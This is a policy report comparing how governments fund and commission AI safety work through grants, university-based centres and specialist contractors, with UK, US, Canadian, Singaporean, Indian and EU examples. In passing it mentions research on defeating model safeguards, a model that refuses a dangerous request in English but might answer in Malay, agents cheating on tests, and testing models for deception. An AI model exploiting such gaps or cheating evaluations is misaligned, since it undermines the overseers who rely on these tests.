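METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, from the opening of a round like this one, the time horizon would grow almost fourfold by the announcement and about 36-fold by the end of a one-year project that began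 that day. The doubling time of 131 days estimated in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) would still give 20-fold growth by the end of the project.

METR's tasks mostly involve software, so these figures do not measure how quickly safety research goes out of date. But they do show that grants are too slow for some work. If ministers want to know whether a model released last month can help with a cyberattack, a university team that starts work seven months from now cannot tell them in time. A study of which tricks defeat a particular model's safeguards would probably appear after the developer had replaced the model.

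Test results for an older model still have some value as a minimum estimate of what newer models can do. If a novice could complete a dangerous task with a 2025 model, a novice could probably do the same with a 2027 model of similar design, unless the newer one has better safeguards. A finding that the older model gave no useful help is much less valuable, but officials usually want that kind of reassurance most.

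Questions about structure stay relevant longer because they do not depend on the model version. Examples include whether any set of rules can make honest reporting the best policy for a system that knows more than its overseer, how to investigate an AI incident in a hospital, and how much skill operators lose when a machine does their job for years. Measurement methods also last fairly well, because an institute can apply a good experimental design to each new model itself. The Silverstein and Ganguli project falls somewhere in between. Its theory could outlast today's models, but part of its testing concerns a component of the transformer, the design behind most current systems. Even theoretical work could become redundant, since a stronger AI system might prove the result first.

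A funder can also decide proposals faster. The Foresight Institute, a private non-profit, reviews proposals every quarter and aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline, according to its *Request for Proposals*. An applicant would therefore wait about three and a half months on average between having an idea and getting a decision, including the wait for the deadline. UKRI piloted distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. This cut the time from deadline to decision by 53 to 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. A similar cut would have reduced the Alignment Project's time from deadline to announcement from 162 days to between 57 and 76. The method is weaker in a small field, where applicants may be assessing their direct rivals.

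### Who chooses the projects

More than 150 external reviewers drew up the shortlist for the Systemic Safety Grants. A panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist before UK AISI made the final selection. This arrangement gave outsiders most of the influence over quality and let the institute decide what it needed.

The Alignment Project relied more on the institute's own process. Before it knew how many people would apply, UK AISI set a timetable that allowed one week to assess every expression of interest. If two people each spent twenty minutes on each of the 800 submissions, the reading alone would take over 530 hours, or a full week for about fourteen staff. This is feasible, but it would leave little time to work through an unfamiliar idea from economics or neuroscience.

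Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors then judged the final versions, though each of the project's funders could also score applications by its own criteria. Keeping sponsors off the panel is sensible, because a scientist who has spent a month improving a proposal will want it to succeed.

In a small field, some overlap between grant recipients and advisers is hard to avoid. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the grants, and is also one of the project's expert advisers. UK AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, which is different from scoring proposals. Still, funders in this position should publish clear conflict-of-interest rules. CRANE, a British cyber security network that gives much smaller grants, bars members of its award panel from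 applying.

Even careful reviewers disagree a good deal. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) examined 2,267 applications to two UKRI research councils and found an average rank correlation of only 0.24 between two reviewers' scores, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Averaging helps, since by a standard formula the mean score of three such reviewers would correlate at about 0.49 with the mean of three others. But when a fund accepts one proposal in thirteen, luck must still decide many of the cases near the cutoff.

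### AI screening and the CRANE dispute

Funding competitions take time, and they are getting bigger. Applications to various funding schemes have grown by between 14% and 142% since the launch of ChatGPT, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*. James Wilsdon, who directs the institute, thinks that researchers' use of AI to write proposals explains a significant part of the growth. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) lists tighter finances as another cause and quotes the science minister, Chris McDonald, calling funding competitions a "value-destroying activity".

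CRANE tried to handle the load with AI. Oxford University leads the network, which has £6 million from one of UKRI's research councils, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. In June 2026, CRANE invited proposals for projects of up to £50,000 each, from a total budget of about £580,000. In the call document, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI tools in "initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions.

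An AI tool then rejected half of the proposals before any human reviewer had read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September. Academics objected strongly. By 5 October CRANE had agreed to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). Successful projects were originally due to start between October and December, so the screening probably saved no time.

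CRANE had given applicants some warning, but "initial assessment" could mean that software would help a reviewer or replace one. The promise of accountable reviewers suggested that it would help. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* is stricter. It allows assessors to use generative AI only to polish the language of their reviews and bars them from entering any part of an application into it. It is debatable whether this rule bound CRANE, because the network was distributing money from a grant it had received, but it had promised to follow norms "broadly consistent" with those of its funder.

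There is a reasonable case for some automated help with reviewing proposals. If a hundred teams apply and each proposal needs three half-day reviews, distributing £580,000 takes 150 days of expert time, worth perhaps £75,000. Yusuf compared six AI models with the original reviewers. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's, not far below the 0.24 between human reviewers. Its correlation with the panel members who made the later decisions was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between panellists. Yusuf concluded that AI scores were too weak to replace the final panel but might help find the weakest proposals or stand in for one reviewer. The study used fairly small models that anyone can download, so the strongest current models may well do better.

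The la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona uses AI to screen grant proposals and has people check the ones it flags. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes a round in which the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 biomedical proposals as unlikely to succeed. Two people read the flagged proposals and put 46 of them back into the competition. They therefore disagreed with the software in 38% of the cases where it recommended rejection, but whether any of the 46 won a grant would be a better test of who was right.

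AI safety funders have a particular reason to be cautious about screening software. The foundation trained its algorithms on past successful applications, and software trained this way will tend to favor proposals that resemble earlier winners. The main reason for an institute to give grants is to get ideas its own staff would not have had, so a tool that removed the oddest tenth of applications could do more damage than one that removed a tenth at random.

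UKRI is taking a safer route with a retrospective trial, one of eight measures it announced in September 2026. The trial will compare what AI would have concluded about old applications with what panels actually decided, so no applicant can lose by it. UKRI will also test having its own staff reject weak proposals early, and will more often limit how many proposals a university can submit. Limits move the work to the universities, which have to run internal competitions and, as Salmon points out, may be less experienced at choosing.

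### Quality and cash flow

Selecting a good proposal does not guarantee good research. A grant funder mostly checks that the team did what it said it would do. Alignment Project teams report against milestones and submit a final evaluation, and UK AISI reviews whether they have met the agreed outcomes. A team could pass all of these checks with a wrong result. Journal peer review comes later and may also miss the error.

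Setting aside money for replication would help. Five per cent of the Alignment Project's £27 million is £1.35 million, the cost of three average grants. That would pay other teams to rerun the few experiments that UK AISI or a developer intends to rely on. The institute would have to relax its preference for novelty, but it would learn more from one failed replication of an important result than from another promising pilot.

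Payment in arrears can also leave a small team short of cash. Spread over a year, the average Alignment Project grant comes to £37,500 a month. If a team reports its March spending at the start of April and is paid at the end of April, it has to cover two months of costs, or £75,000, from its own funds. A large university could do this easily, but a four-person non-profit might need a loan or decide not to apply, even though it is eligible.

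The rule does protect taxpayers, since a team that collapses halfway will not have received the full grant. UK AISI will also consider a single advance payment in exceptional circumstances. It could reasonably make advance payment normal for small teams, paying one month's costs up front and holding back the final instalment until the work is complete. This would put £37,500 at risk on an average grant.

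### Work that would have happened anyway

The Challenge Fund asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant will claim to meet this condition, and an assessor can rarely prove otherwise. Professors at Yale and Stanford have salaries and other funding. LawZero exists to build the kind of system that its grant supports, so the grant probably expanded or sped up work that LawZero would have done anyway.

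The effect on the economists is probably different. Bergemann and Morris would certainly have written papers on mechanism design without UK AISI, but perhaps not about overseeing AI. If a grant persuades well-known people in another discipline to spend a year on the subject, and their students notice, the funder has paid for something new. There is also modest evidence that some applicants had no other backer, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about whether teams rejected by the two earlier programmes could submit the same application again.

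UK AISI could find out more about how much its grants changed, at little cost, by following up the 41 of 101 shortlisted teams it turned down. Many of them must have been nearly as good as the winners. The more of these teams that have done the research anyway by 2027, the less difference the grants made. Two years of publications and a short questionnaire would be enough for a rough answer.

### The second round

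In February 2026 UK AISI announced that applications for another round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. It later changed the notice on the project's website to say that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 and that further academic grant programmes are expected. The notice gives no name, budget or date for these programmes, and no reason for the change. The departure of Irving and other alignment researchers to Resolution may have contributed, but that is a guess.

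Researchers seeking British public funding in the autumn could apply to ARIA, which offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for AI-assisted cyber defence, with a deadline of 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. This was hardly a substitute, because it suited large teams working on a defined engineering problem. An economist with an idea about oversight would not have qualified.

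Funding gaps like this make it hard for universities to keep researchers. A department that hired a postdoc for a one-year project has to tell her well before it ends whether there will be a second year, and it cannot promise one based on an unnamed future programme. She will look for another job, quite possibly outside AI safety, and take the expertise that the grant paid for with her.

Longer grants would reduce the problem, and UKRI plans larger and longer awards for research on government priorities. Salmon reports that Hetan Shah, the chief executive of the British Academy, has warned that in the humanities and social sciences "bigger isn't always better". Larger grants would also reduce variety, because the same budget would fund fewer teams. If the Alignment Project had given every team its maximum of £1 million, it could have funded 27 teams instead of 60. If each team had a 3% chance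 of producing something important, the chance that at least one would do so would fall from 84% to 56%. The extra time and money would have to more than double each team's chances to make up the difference.

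## The case for joint centres and institutes based at universities

A university with several years of funding can keep a research team together. It can promise a postdoc a second and third year, so when a new model comes out, the government can call on people who tested the last one. A team funded for a single project has often dispersed by the time officials have a follow-up question.

Some problems in testing AI also take longer to solve than one grant lasts. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, argue that many comparisons between AI systems are really "apples-to-oranges", partly because evaluators use different scenarios. If one team tested a model on answering bank employees' questions and another tested a rival model on drafting reports of suspected money laundering, scores of 90% and 80% would not show which model is better. Nobody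 yet knows how similar two scenarios must be for a fair comparison. To find out, researchers have to agree on definitions, try them on many systems and persuade other evaluators to adopt them, and a one-year project might get only as far as agreeing on the definitions.

Studying rare failures also takes patience. If a system passes *n* tests without failing, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses therefore takes about 300,000 tests in a row without a failure. This is impractical if a person has to check every answer, so statisticians are looking for methods that need fewer tests, and they then have to show that those methods can be trusted.

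A joint centre also lets government scientists and academics design tests together, whereas a grant holder may see officials only at progress meetings. A professor who would never give up tenure for a civil service job might spend a third of her time at such a centre. The practical advantages are even greater for a small country, because a university already has computers, an ethics board, a payroll and students, so the government can have a working institute without first building a laboratory.

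### The centre at Carnegie Mellon

In September 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million to set up the AI Measurement Science and Engineering centre (AIMSEC). According to NIST, the centre would develop metrics, tools and procedures for evaluating AI and support the agency's AI Innovation Lab, which is separate from US CAISI. Like US CAISI, AIMSEC cannot compel a developer to do anything.

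Carnegie Mellon University largely runs AIMSEC. The centre's research director, Ramayya Krishnan, is a professor there, and the experts named in the university's *Measuring & Managing AI Risk* are also on its faculty. The centre's funding gave NIST access to substantial existing resources. The university expected AIMSEC to coordinate with several existing groups, including a Defense Department-funded centre that helps the military assess whether AI systems are trustworthy.

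NIST's rules allow the programme behind the award to give either grants or cooperative agreements, and HigherGov, a database of federal awards, records this one as a grant. NIST can therefore steer the centre towards a subject, but it cannot use the grant to order a test of a particular model at short notice.

The clearest joint product is the study by Choong and colleagues, whose first two authors work at NIST and the rest at Carnegie Mellon. They wanted a repeatable way to turn a vague idea for using AI into something an evaluator could test. Experts from the financial industry first filled in a worksheet for each use, such as drafting the reports that banks file on suspicious transactions. The worksheet covered users, intended outcomes, possible harms and measures of success.

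A language model then expanded the uses in three stages. It proposed titles and short descriptions, added details such as users, risks and metrics, and wrote a full narrative with an objective for the evaluation. People reviewed its work after each stage. This produced 107 scenarios, which Choong and colleagues describe as preparation for future evaluations. They have not yet shown that tests based on these scenarios predict how well a system works in a real bank.

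According to Carnegie Mellon University, AIMSEC also introduced MARS, an open-source software environment for testing AI systems, on 28 September 2026. Because other researchers can use and inspect it, MARS may matter more than any single paper.

The publication list is harder to judge because it may include work that NIST did not pay for. Carnegie Mellon University lists fourteen papers from 2026, on subjects as varied as cheating on tests of AI agents, advice for transplant patients and cultural detail in stories written by AI. One proposes a way to measure very high reliability with fewer tests. The centre's website has described these lists as publications from affiliated faculty. Counting only the papers that acknowledge the NIST award would give a better idea of what the $6 million paid for.

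The award was also short for a centre whose main advantage should be permanence. HigherGov lists it as running for two years, from 1 October 2024 to 1 October 2026, while an American doctorate usually takes five years or more. At roughly $200,000 a year per researcher with overheads, $3 million a year pays for fifteen people. AIMSEC was still active after the end date, with a workshop for 120 people planned with Microsoft Research on 22 and 23 October. The HigherGov record dates from the first days of the award, so NIST may have extended it since. If it did not, Carnegie Mellon's funding lasted only a year longer than a one-year grant from UK AISI.

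### Canada's research programme at CIFAR

The Canadian government handed the running of a whole research programme to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit in Toronto that funds researchers at universities across the country. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register records a contribution of C$27 million from November 2024 to March 2029. That is about C$6.1 million a year, or very roughly a twentieth of UK AISI's funding in 2025.

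In return, the government expects knowledge that policymakers can use, collaboration between universities and other bodies, and trained people who stay in Canada. The register does not list tests of particular models among the expected results. The National Research Council, a federal body, handles research that the government itself directs.

CIFAR set up an advisory council with seats for outside researchers and representatives of CIFAR and the National Research Council. The council meets monthly, and members get a small honorarium. Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto direct the programme.

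*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme awarded C$2.4 million to twelve projects in 2025. In one of them, the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre, studied the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. Mila, its counterpart in Montreal, is working on safeguards for people who use companion chatbots.

Twelve more projects followed in early 2026. Four are Canada's part of the UK-led Alignment Project and get C$165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In one of these four, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is adapting statistical tools for rare events to language models. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the other eight, which share just over C$1 million and draw on the social sciences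 and humanities. For example, economists and computer scientists in British Columbia are studying how a government might certify an AI system for a particular professional job.

These awards add up to a little over C$4 million, about 15% of the contribution, in the first third of the agreement. CIFAR has other costs, and new programmes start slowly. But most of the researchers have no more security than UK AISI's grant holders. The first ten projects got C$100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The government gave CIFAR more than four years of stability, and CIFAR has passed little of it on to researchers. It could easily fund a few five-year posts with the remaining money.

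### Singapore's institute inside a university

Singapore made an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its national institute. The centre works on privacy and trustworthy AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, and the National Research Foundation had already put S$50 million into it, according to CIO World Asia's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). The Edge Markets reported that the investment would last five years, an average of S$10 million a year.

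That sum predates the centre's new role and also covers other technologies, such as ways to analyse data without revealing it, so the amount available for AI safety is probably smaller. Singapore still avoided much of the work of building an institute from scratch. Singapore AISI describes the centre as the designated institute, working in partnership with IMDA. The centre has no power over developers.

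The institute has been productive for its size. It has worked with South Korea's institute to test AI agents on routine tasks, mainly for leaks of sensitive data. It also published the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an updated international statement of research priorities, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*. Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise Agentic Testing Evaluation Report* describes tests it ran with several other institutes, which checked models for leaks, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

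The joint testing drew on the participants' different languages. Testing in several languages is a sensible speciality for a small country, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Malay, and a larger institute could easily fail to check.

The government has kept some of the work outside the university. In May 2026 the minister Josephine Teo announced a programme to accredit private companies that test AI, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Accreditation affects which companies win business, and a minister can answer for such decisions more easily than a professor.

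### India's network of cells

The Indian government has spread its institute across many organisations and kept the power to assign their work. In May 2025 IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, invited universities, companies and public bodies to become partners. Each partner would set up a "cell", and the central institute would assign each cell work that suited its expertise and could change that work as needs changed.

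This arrangement suits a large country with good engineering departments in dozens of cities. A cell with Tamil speakers could test a model's Tamil, and the hub could give a statistical problem to whichever institute had the right statistician. The rules also offer some protection against foreign influence. According to fundsforNGOs' summary of the call, a partner must be at least 51% Indian-owned and cannot be a subsidiary of a foreign company, which excludes the Indian branches of American AI developers.

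This approach has fewer visible results so far. The call page names no budget for the cells. IndiaAI also funds separate research projects. It chose eight in the first round, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, and five from more than 400 proposals in the second, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described tools and frameworks as under development.

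Coordination may be the hardest part. If ten cells each test models in their own way, India will have the same trouble that Choong and colleagues describe in comparing results, but within a single institute. The hub therefore needs enough scientists of its own to write common methods and notice when a cell does poor work.

### MITRE and the NIST consortium

Governments can also partner with organisations other than universities. In December 2025 NIST gave $20 million, more than three times AIMSEC's award, to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. According to NIST, MITRE will set up one centre to bring AI into American manufacturing and another to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

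MITRE plans to use its existing AI laboratory and computing facilities, as well as ATT&CK, the public catalogue of hackers' techniques that it maintains. Its staff do not have to teach, and its projects do not stop because a doctoral student graduates. American rules also allow federally funded research centres unusual access to sensitive government data and require them to avoid conflicts of interest.

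A university is still the better choice for training new people and for questions that nobody in government has asked. MITRE's two centres also have a different purpose from AIMSEC. NIST wants the centres to develop AI agents and get industry to use them, as well as to evaluate the technology. A centre that has to promote a product may be reluctant to find fault with it.

NIST also gets outside expertise without paying for it. Its consortium, which began with more than 280 organisations, requires each member to sign a CRADA. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and announced six task groups:

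- preliminary drafts of testing standards;
- tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI;
- gaps in evaluation methods;
- weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis;
- standard templates for documenting data, models and tests;
- chemical and biological security.

A consortium is good at collecting views and spotting disagreements before a standard becomes final, but less good at running long experiments, because members have to pay their own staff. A large AI company can spare an engineer for consortium work much more easily than a university can spare a postdoc, so the people who help write the tests may well work for the companies that will have to pass them.

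Members also give up some freedom to speak. Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, they may describe the consortium publicly only by using a paragraph NIST has written, although they can repost NIST's announcements. NIST staff will review and clear opinion articles that members want to publish. By contrast, Krishnan and two colleagues published a policy memo in October 2026 proposing a national network of accredited sites for testing software safely.

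### Who sets the agenda

| Arrangement | Average public money per year | Who chooses the work | Who employs the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMSEC | $3 million | Mostly Carnegie Mellon, within NIST's aims | Carnegie Mellon and NIST |
| CIFAR programme | C$6.1 million | CIFAR, with advice from its council | Mostly universities |
| Singapore's institute | S$10 million for the whole Digital Trust Centre | The centre, in partnership with IMDA | Mostly the university |
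| India's cells | Not stated in the call | The central institute | The partner organisations |
| MITRE centres | $20 million in total | NIST sets the two fields | MITRE |
| NIST consortium | None for members | NIST | The members |

Academics have the most freedom in Canada and have used it. In early 2025, the co-directors planned to start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a much more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). A year later, CIFAR funded its four projects under the Alignment Project, which is largely about keeping control of very capable systems. Its projects now range from Indigenous control of data to mathematical guarantees about groups of AI agents.

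A minister who needed an answer about one model could find this frustrating. The Indian arrangement should serve that minister better but produce less original research, because a cell that carries out assigned work has less chance to discover that officials have asked the wrong question. A centre could reasonably split its budget between the government's questions and its faculty's. If NIST had reserved a quarter of AIMSEC's money for its own questions, it would have had $750,000 a year for them, and the faculty could have planned the rest.

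### When a government changes priorities

American policy has changed a great deal since NIST founded AIMSEC under President Biden. The consortium had "safety" in its name until May 2026, and FedScoop saw the new version as part of a trend away from safety. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay, and NIST did not expect activities to resume "in earnest" until August. NIST also had to restart the group on chemical and biological security, where a long interruption is hard to justify.

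AIMSEC came through these changes fairly well, probably in part because NIST had committed the whole $6 million at the start. The university also did not have to adopt the term "super intelligence", because the directive behind it covers only federal agencies (The News International, *Trump's super intelligence rebrand*, 2026), so AIMSEC is still a centre for AI measurement.

This protection has limits, because US federal rules can let an agency end a grant that no longer fits its priorities, and many universities lost grants that way in 2025. A government that honours its agreements can still decline to renew them. Canada's agreement runs until 2029 and has already outlasted a change of prime minister, so it is the better model in this respect. Renewing a centre's funding two years before it expires would help more, because researchers would know in time whether to look for other jobs.

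### Who answers for the work

Hosting an institute at a university can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. If Singapore's institute declared a model safe and someone then used the model to commit a large fraud, the public might blame the university, IMDA or the minister. The centre's official title also makes it harder to tell whether its papers represent the government's view or only their authors'. A published agreement could settle most of this by naming who approves each evaluation and who answers questions about it.

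Professors may also have outside interests. In 2025, for example, Zico Kolter was both on AIMSEC's affiliated faculty and on OpenAI's board. That would be a good reason to keep him out of an official test of an OpenAI model, though it does not make his research on measurement any less useful. Civil servants face strict rules on outside roles, and a government that makes a campus centre part of its testing system should apply similar rules to the people who run the tests.

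### Effects on official evaluations

Singapore has the strongest record with joint university centres because its centre runs the national institute's evaluations. The centre's methods are official from the start, and other governments have used some of them in joint testing.

There is much less evidence for AIMSEC. The 107 banking scenarios could become part of a NIST evaluation, but Choong and colleagues call their work one stage of a longer effort. In early December 2026, the twenty latest items on NIST's AI news page included new drafts on measuring uplift and on preparing for incidents during training and testing, but none of the twenty summaries mentions AIMSEC. AIMSEC may still have contributed, since academics often influence drafts through meetings and comments that leave little public record.

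Before AIMSEC existed, Carnegie Mellon researchers had already helped NIST with guidelines on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and with putting its framework for managing AI risks into practice, according to the university's *Block Center to be Key Partner in New AI Cooperative Research Center*. So a university can influence official methods without a joint centre, and some of what AIMSEC achieves might have happened anyway.

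Canada and Singapore both belong to the ten-member international network that agreed on a set of practices in NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. The agreement did affect official methods, but because ten members negotiated the document, readers cannot tell which ideas came from CIFAR's researchers or from Nanyang. Governments could make the centres' influence much easier to see if the agency that receives a new method from a centre published, within a year, whether it had adopted the method and, if not, what was wrong with it.

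## The case for consultants and specialist contractors

When a government needs virologists for a few months, or somebody to recruit volunteers for a single study, it can hire them under a contract that specifies what they must deliver and by when. They return to their other clients when the work is done.

A contract can also protect sensitive work. Officials can control publication and require the supplier to work on government computers and destroy every copy of the results. A university could accept such terms, but many academics would not want to, because unpublished reports do little for their careers.

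Some suppliers can also work on a scale that an institute could not easily match. UK AISI has a £5 million contract with Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), the contract covers about twenty uplift studies with an average of 200 participants each, and 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with around 1,000 participants and some with as many as 25,000. An uplift study with two groups of 100 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 30%. The margin for two groups of 30 is nearly twice as large.

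### How a government buys an evaluation

Officials start by specifying the test, because a supplier asked only for "an assessment of chemical risk" can deliver one without answering their question. According to the contract notice reproduced on Stotles' *AISI ChemBio* page, UK AISI asked for questions or tasks for its chemistry and biology tests, rubrics for grading the answers, and experts to do some of the grading. It also asked for expert baselines, which are the scores human specialists get on the same questions. A model's score of 60% is hard to interpret until officials know whether a working chemist would get 40% or 90%.

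An open competition for a supplier can take months, so the British government keeps lists of companies that have already passed basic checks. UK AISI used the list of AI suppliers to find a partner for research on models' cyber abilities and their capacity to act on their own. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 18 organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized, and the winner was Rethink Priorities UK, part of a non-profit research group. The contract is worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate.

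Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and "social value", such as local jobs or training, for 10%. Suppose one bidder earns 80 out of 100 for quality and charges £5 million, while another earns 65 and charges £3.5 million. Under a common formula, the cheapest bid gets all 20 points for price and the others get proportionally fewer. The first bidder gets 56 points for quality and 14 for price, a total of 70. The second gets 45.5 and 20, a total of 65.5, so it loses despite charging 30% less, unless it is more than 4.5 points ahead on social value.

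Officials can also skip the competition if only one supplier can do the job. UK AISI did this in February 2024, when it was three months old and needed cyber evaluations. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) records a £195,434 contract with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and cites "technical reasons" for not holding a competition. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register, lists what appears to be the same contract with a closing date of 15 January and a start date of 1 February, so the institute had help within weeks. The register gives the value as £293,151, though, which is exactly 50% more. Without a rival bid, outsiders cannot easily judge whether either price was fair.

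Security vetting comes next if the supplier will see secret material. British officials normally expect five years' residence in the UK before they clear someone for regular access to secret documents. This causes difficulty when the best firm is American. The institute can divide the job, so that the foreign firm builds a test from public information and cleared staff add the classified parts.

Officials must also look for conflicts of interest. The European Commission (2025) includes separate terms for ordinary conflicts and "professional conflicting interests" in its service contracts. Owning shares in a developer would be an ordinary conflict. A professional one arises when a supplier's other work affects its ability to do the job properly, for example if it helped the developer build the safeguards it is now hired to attack. Officials can respond by requiring a separate team, removing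 that developer's model from the contract or choosing another supplier.

When the work arrives, the buyer has to test it before paying. Suppose a contractor delivers 500 biology questions under a contract that allows 2% of the answers to be wrong. The institute gives a random 50 to two outside biologists, who find four wrong answers. If the true error rate were 2%, a sample of that size would contain four or more errors less than 2% of the time, so the institute has good grounds to send the whole set back. Officials with no biologist to call on would probably have accepted the set and then mistaken the contractor's errors for strengths or weaknesses in the next model they tested.

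The contract should also settle who owns the test. A supplier normally keeps what it had before the contract and licenses it to the buyer, but the buyer can insist on owning anything new. Ownership matters for AI tests because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. If the supplier keeps a new test and sells it to a developer the following year, the developer could train its models on the test, and the government could no longer rely on their results.

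### The EU AI Office's tender

The EU AI Office has contracted out some of the technical work behind its enforcement of the AI Act. The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which concern AI's effects on society. The sixth is for software and computing to test AI agents.

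In each of the five risk lots, the contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and what level of ability should cause alarm. It then builds new tests, private to the Commission, and fits existing public ones into the same scheme. It writes a standard procedure for assessing risk, briefs officials regularly and carries out complex evaluations on request. The contractors get no legal powers. Only the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model, and its officials would have to defend the contractor's evidence if the developer went to court.

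The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender's value at €9.08 million. By July 2025, the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro listed it at €9.33 million in *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025). FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the weapons lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks, and the group also has three subcontractors, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

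The advertised value of the weapons lot was €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M here*, a post by an adviser who helps companies bid for EU contracts. Split between six organisations over three years, the money averages €100,000 a year each, roughly enough to employ one experienced researcher. That seems modest for workshops, private tests and evaluations on request across four kinds of weapon.

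Specialists won the weapons lot, and the consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical one with a team that includes a Dutch research institute, an organisation that audits algorithms, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. These results were better than the pattern the adviser complained about, in which AI contracts kept going to standard consultants who knew the paperwork but little about AI. Technopolis had helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models, so it knew the client and the subject. That experience may have helped it win on merit, but it also makes competing harder for newcomers.

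Bids for the tender closed on 25 August 2025, and FAR.AI announced its win 161 days later, on 2 February 2026. UK AISI's Alignment Project took only one day longer to get from its deadline to its public announcement. A contract is faster than a grant mainly after it has been signed. The AI Office can now order a red-teaming exercise on a new model without holding another competition, and the sociotechnical contract runs until the end of 2028.

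### Firms and individual academics

Officials who need one person's judgement can hire an academic by the day. If the rate were £700 a day, a chemistry professor who spent eight days checking a grading rubric would cost £5,600. A firm would charge more because it also supplies a project manager, insurance, secure computers and somebody to take over if the professor falls ill. These extras are worth paying for on a six-month study, but probably not for eight days' work.

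The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights used an intermediate approach. In September 2025, it invited suppliers to propose one or more experts for eleven months of research on AI and rights (FRA, 2025). Asking suppliers to propose the experts protects the agency from a familiar trick in consultancy, in which a firm wins the contract with a famous name and then sends junior staff. One person could fill both the legal and the technical role.

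Hiring many individuals takes a lot of work. Since 2017 a British public body has had to decide whether each freelancer who works through a company should pay tax like an employee, and a university may have to agree to its professor's outside job. UK AISI avoided much of this work on the International AI Safety Report by giving Mila, the Montreal research institute, a £720,000 contract to find, employ and pay the writers, designers and proofreaders, according to AISI (2025). It has also paid the company Smarter Society to administer a fund for outside evaluations, under a £2.3 million contract that ran for five months from October 2024. The DSIT (2025) notice about that contract is dated October 2025, six months after the work ended, which is late for anyone who wanted to question it.

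General management consultants do a different job from specialist firms or academics. KPMG's Dublin office received €60,000 to plan how to set up a coordinating regulator for the AI Act, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Provision of Consultancy on Implementation plan to establish coordinating regulator/Authority*. Such a plan requires knowledge of how public bodies work. A regulator ought to have that knowledge itself before long, but it has less reason to keep a permanent panel of 25,000 study participants.

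### A few hundred evaluators

There are very few specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the non-profits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI for safety probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, at 15 to 20. UK AISI may account for a third of the total. Large consultancies and security companies have many more people, but most of them have never tested a frontier model.

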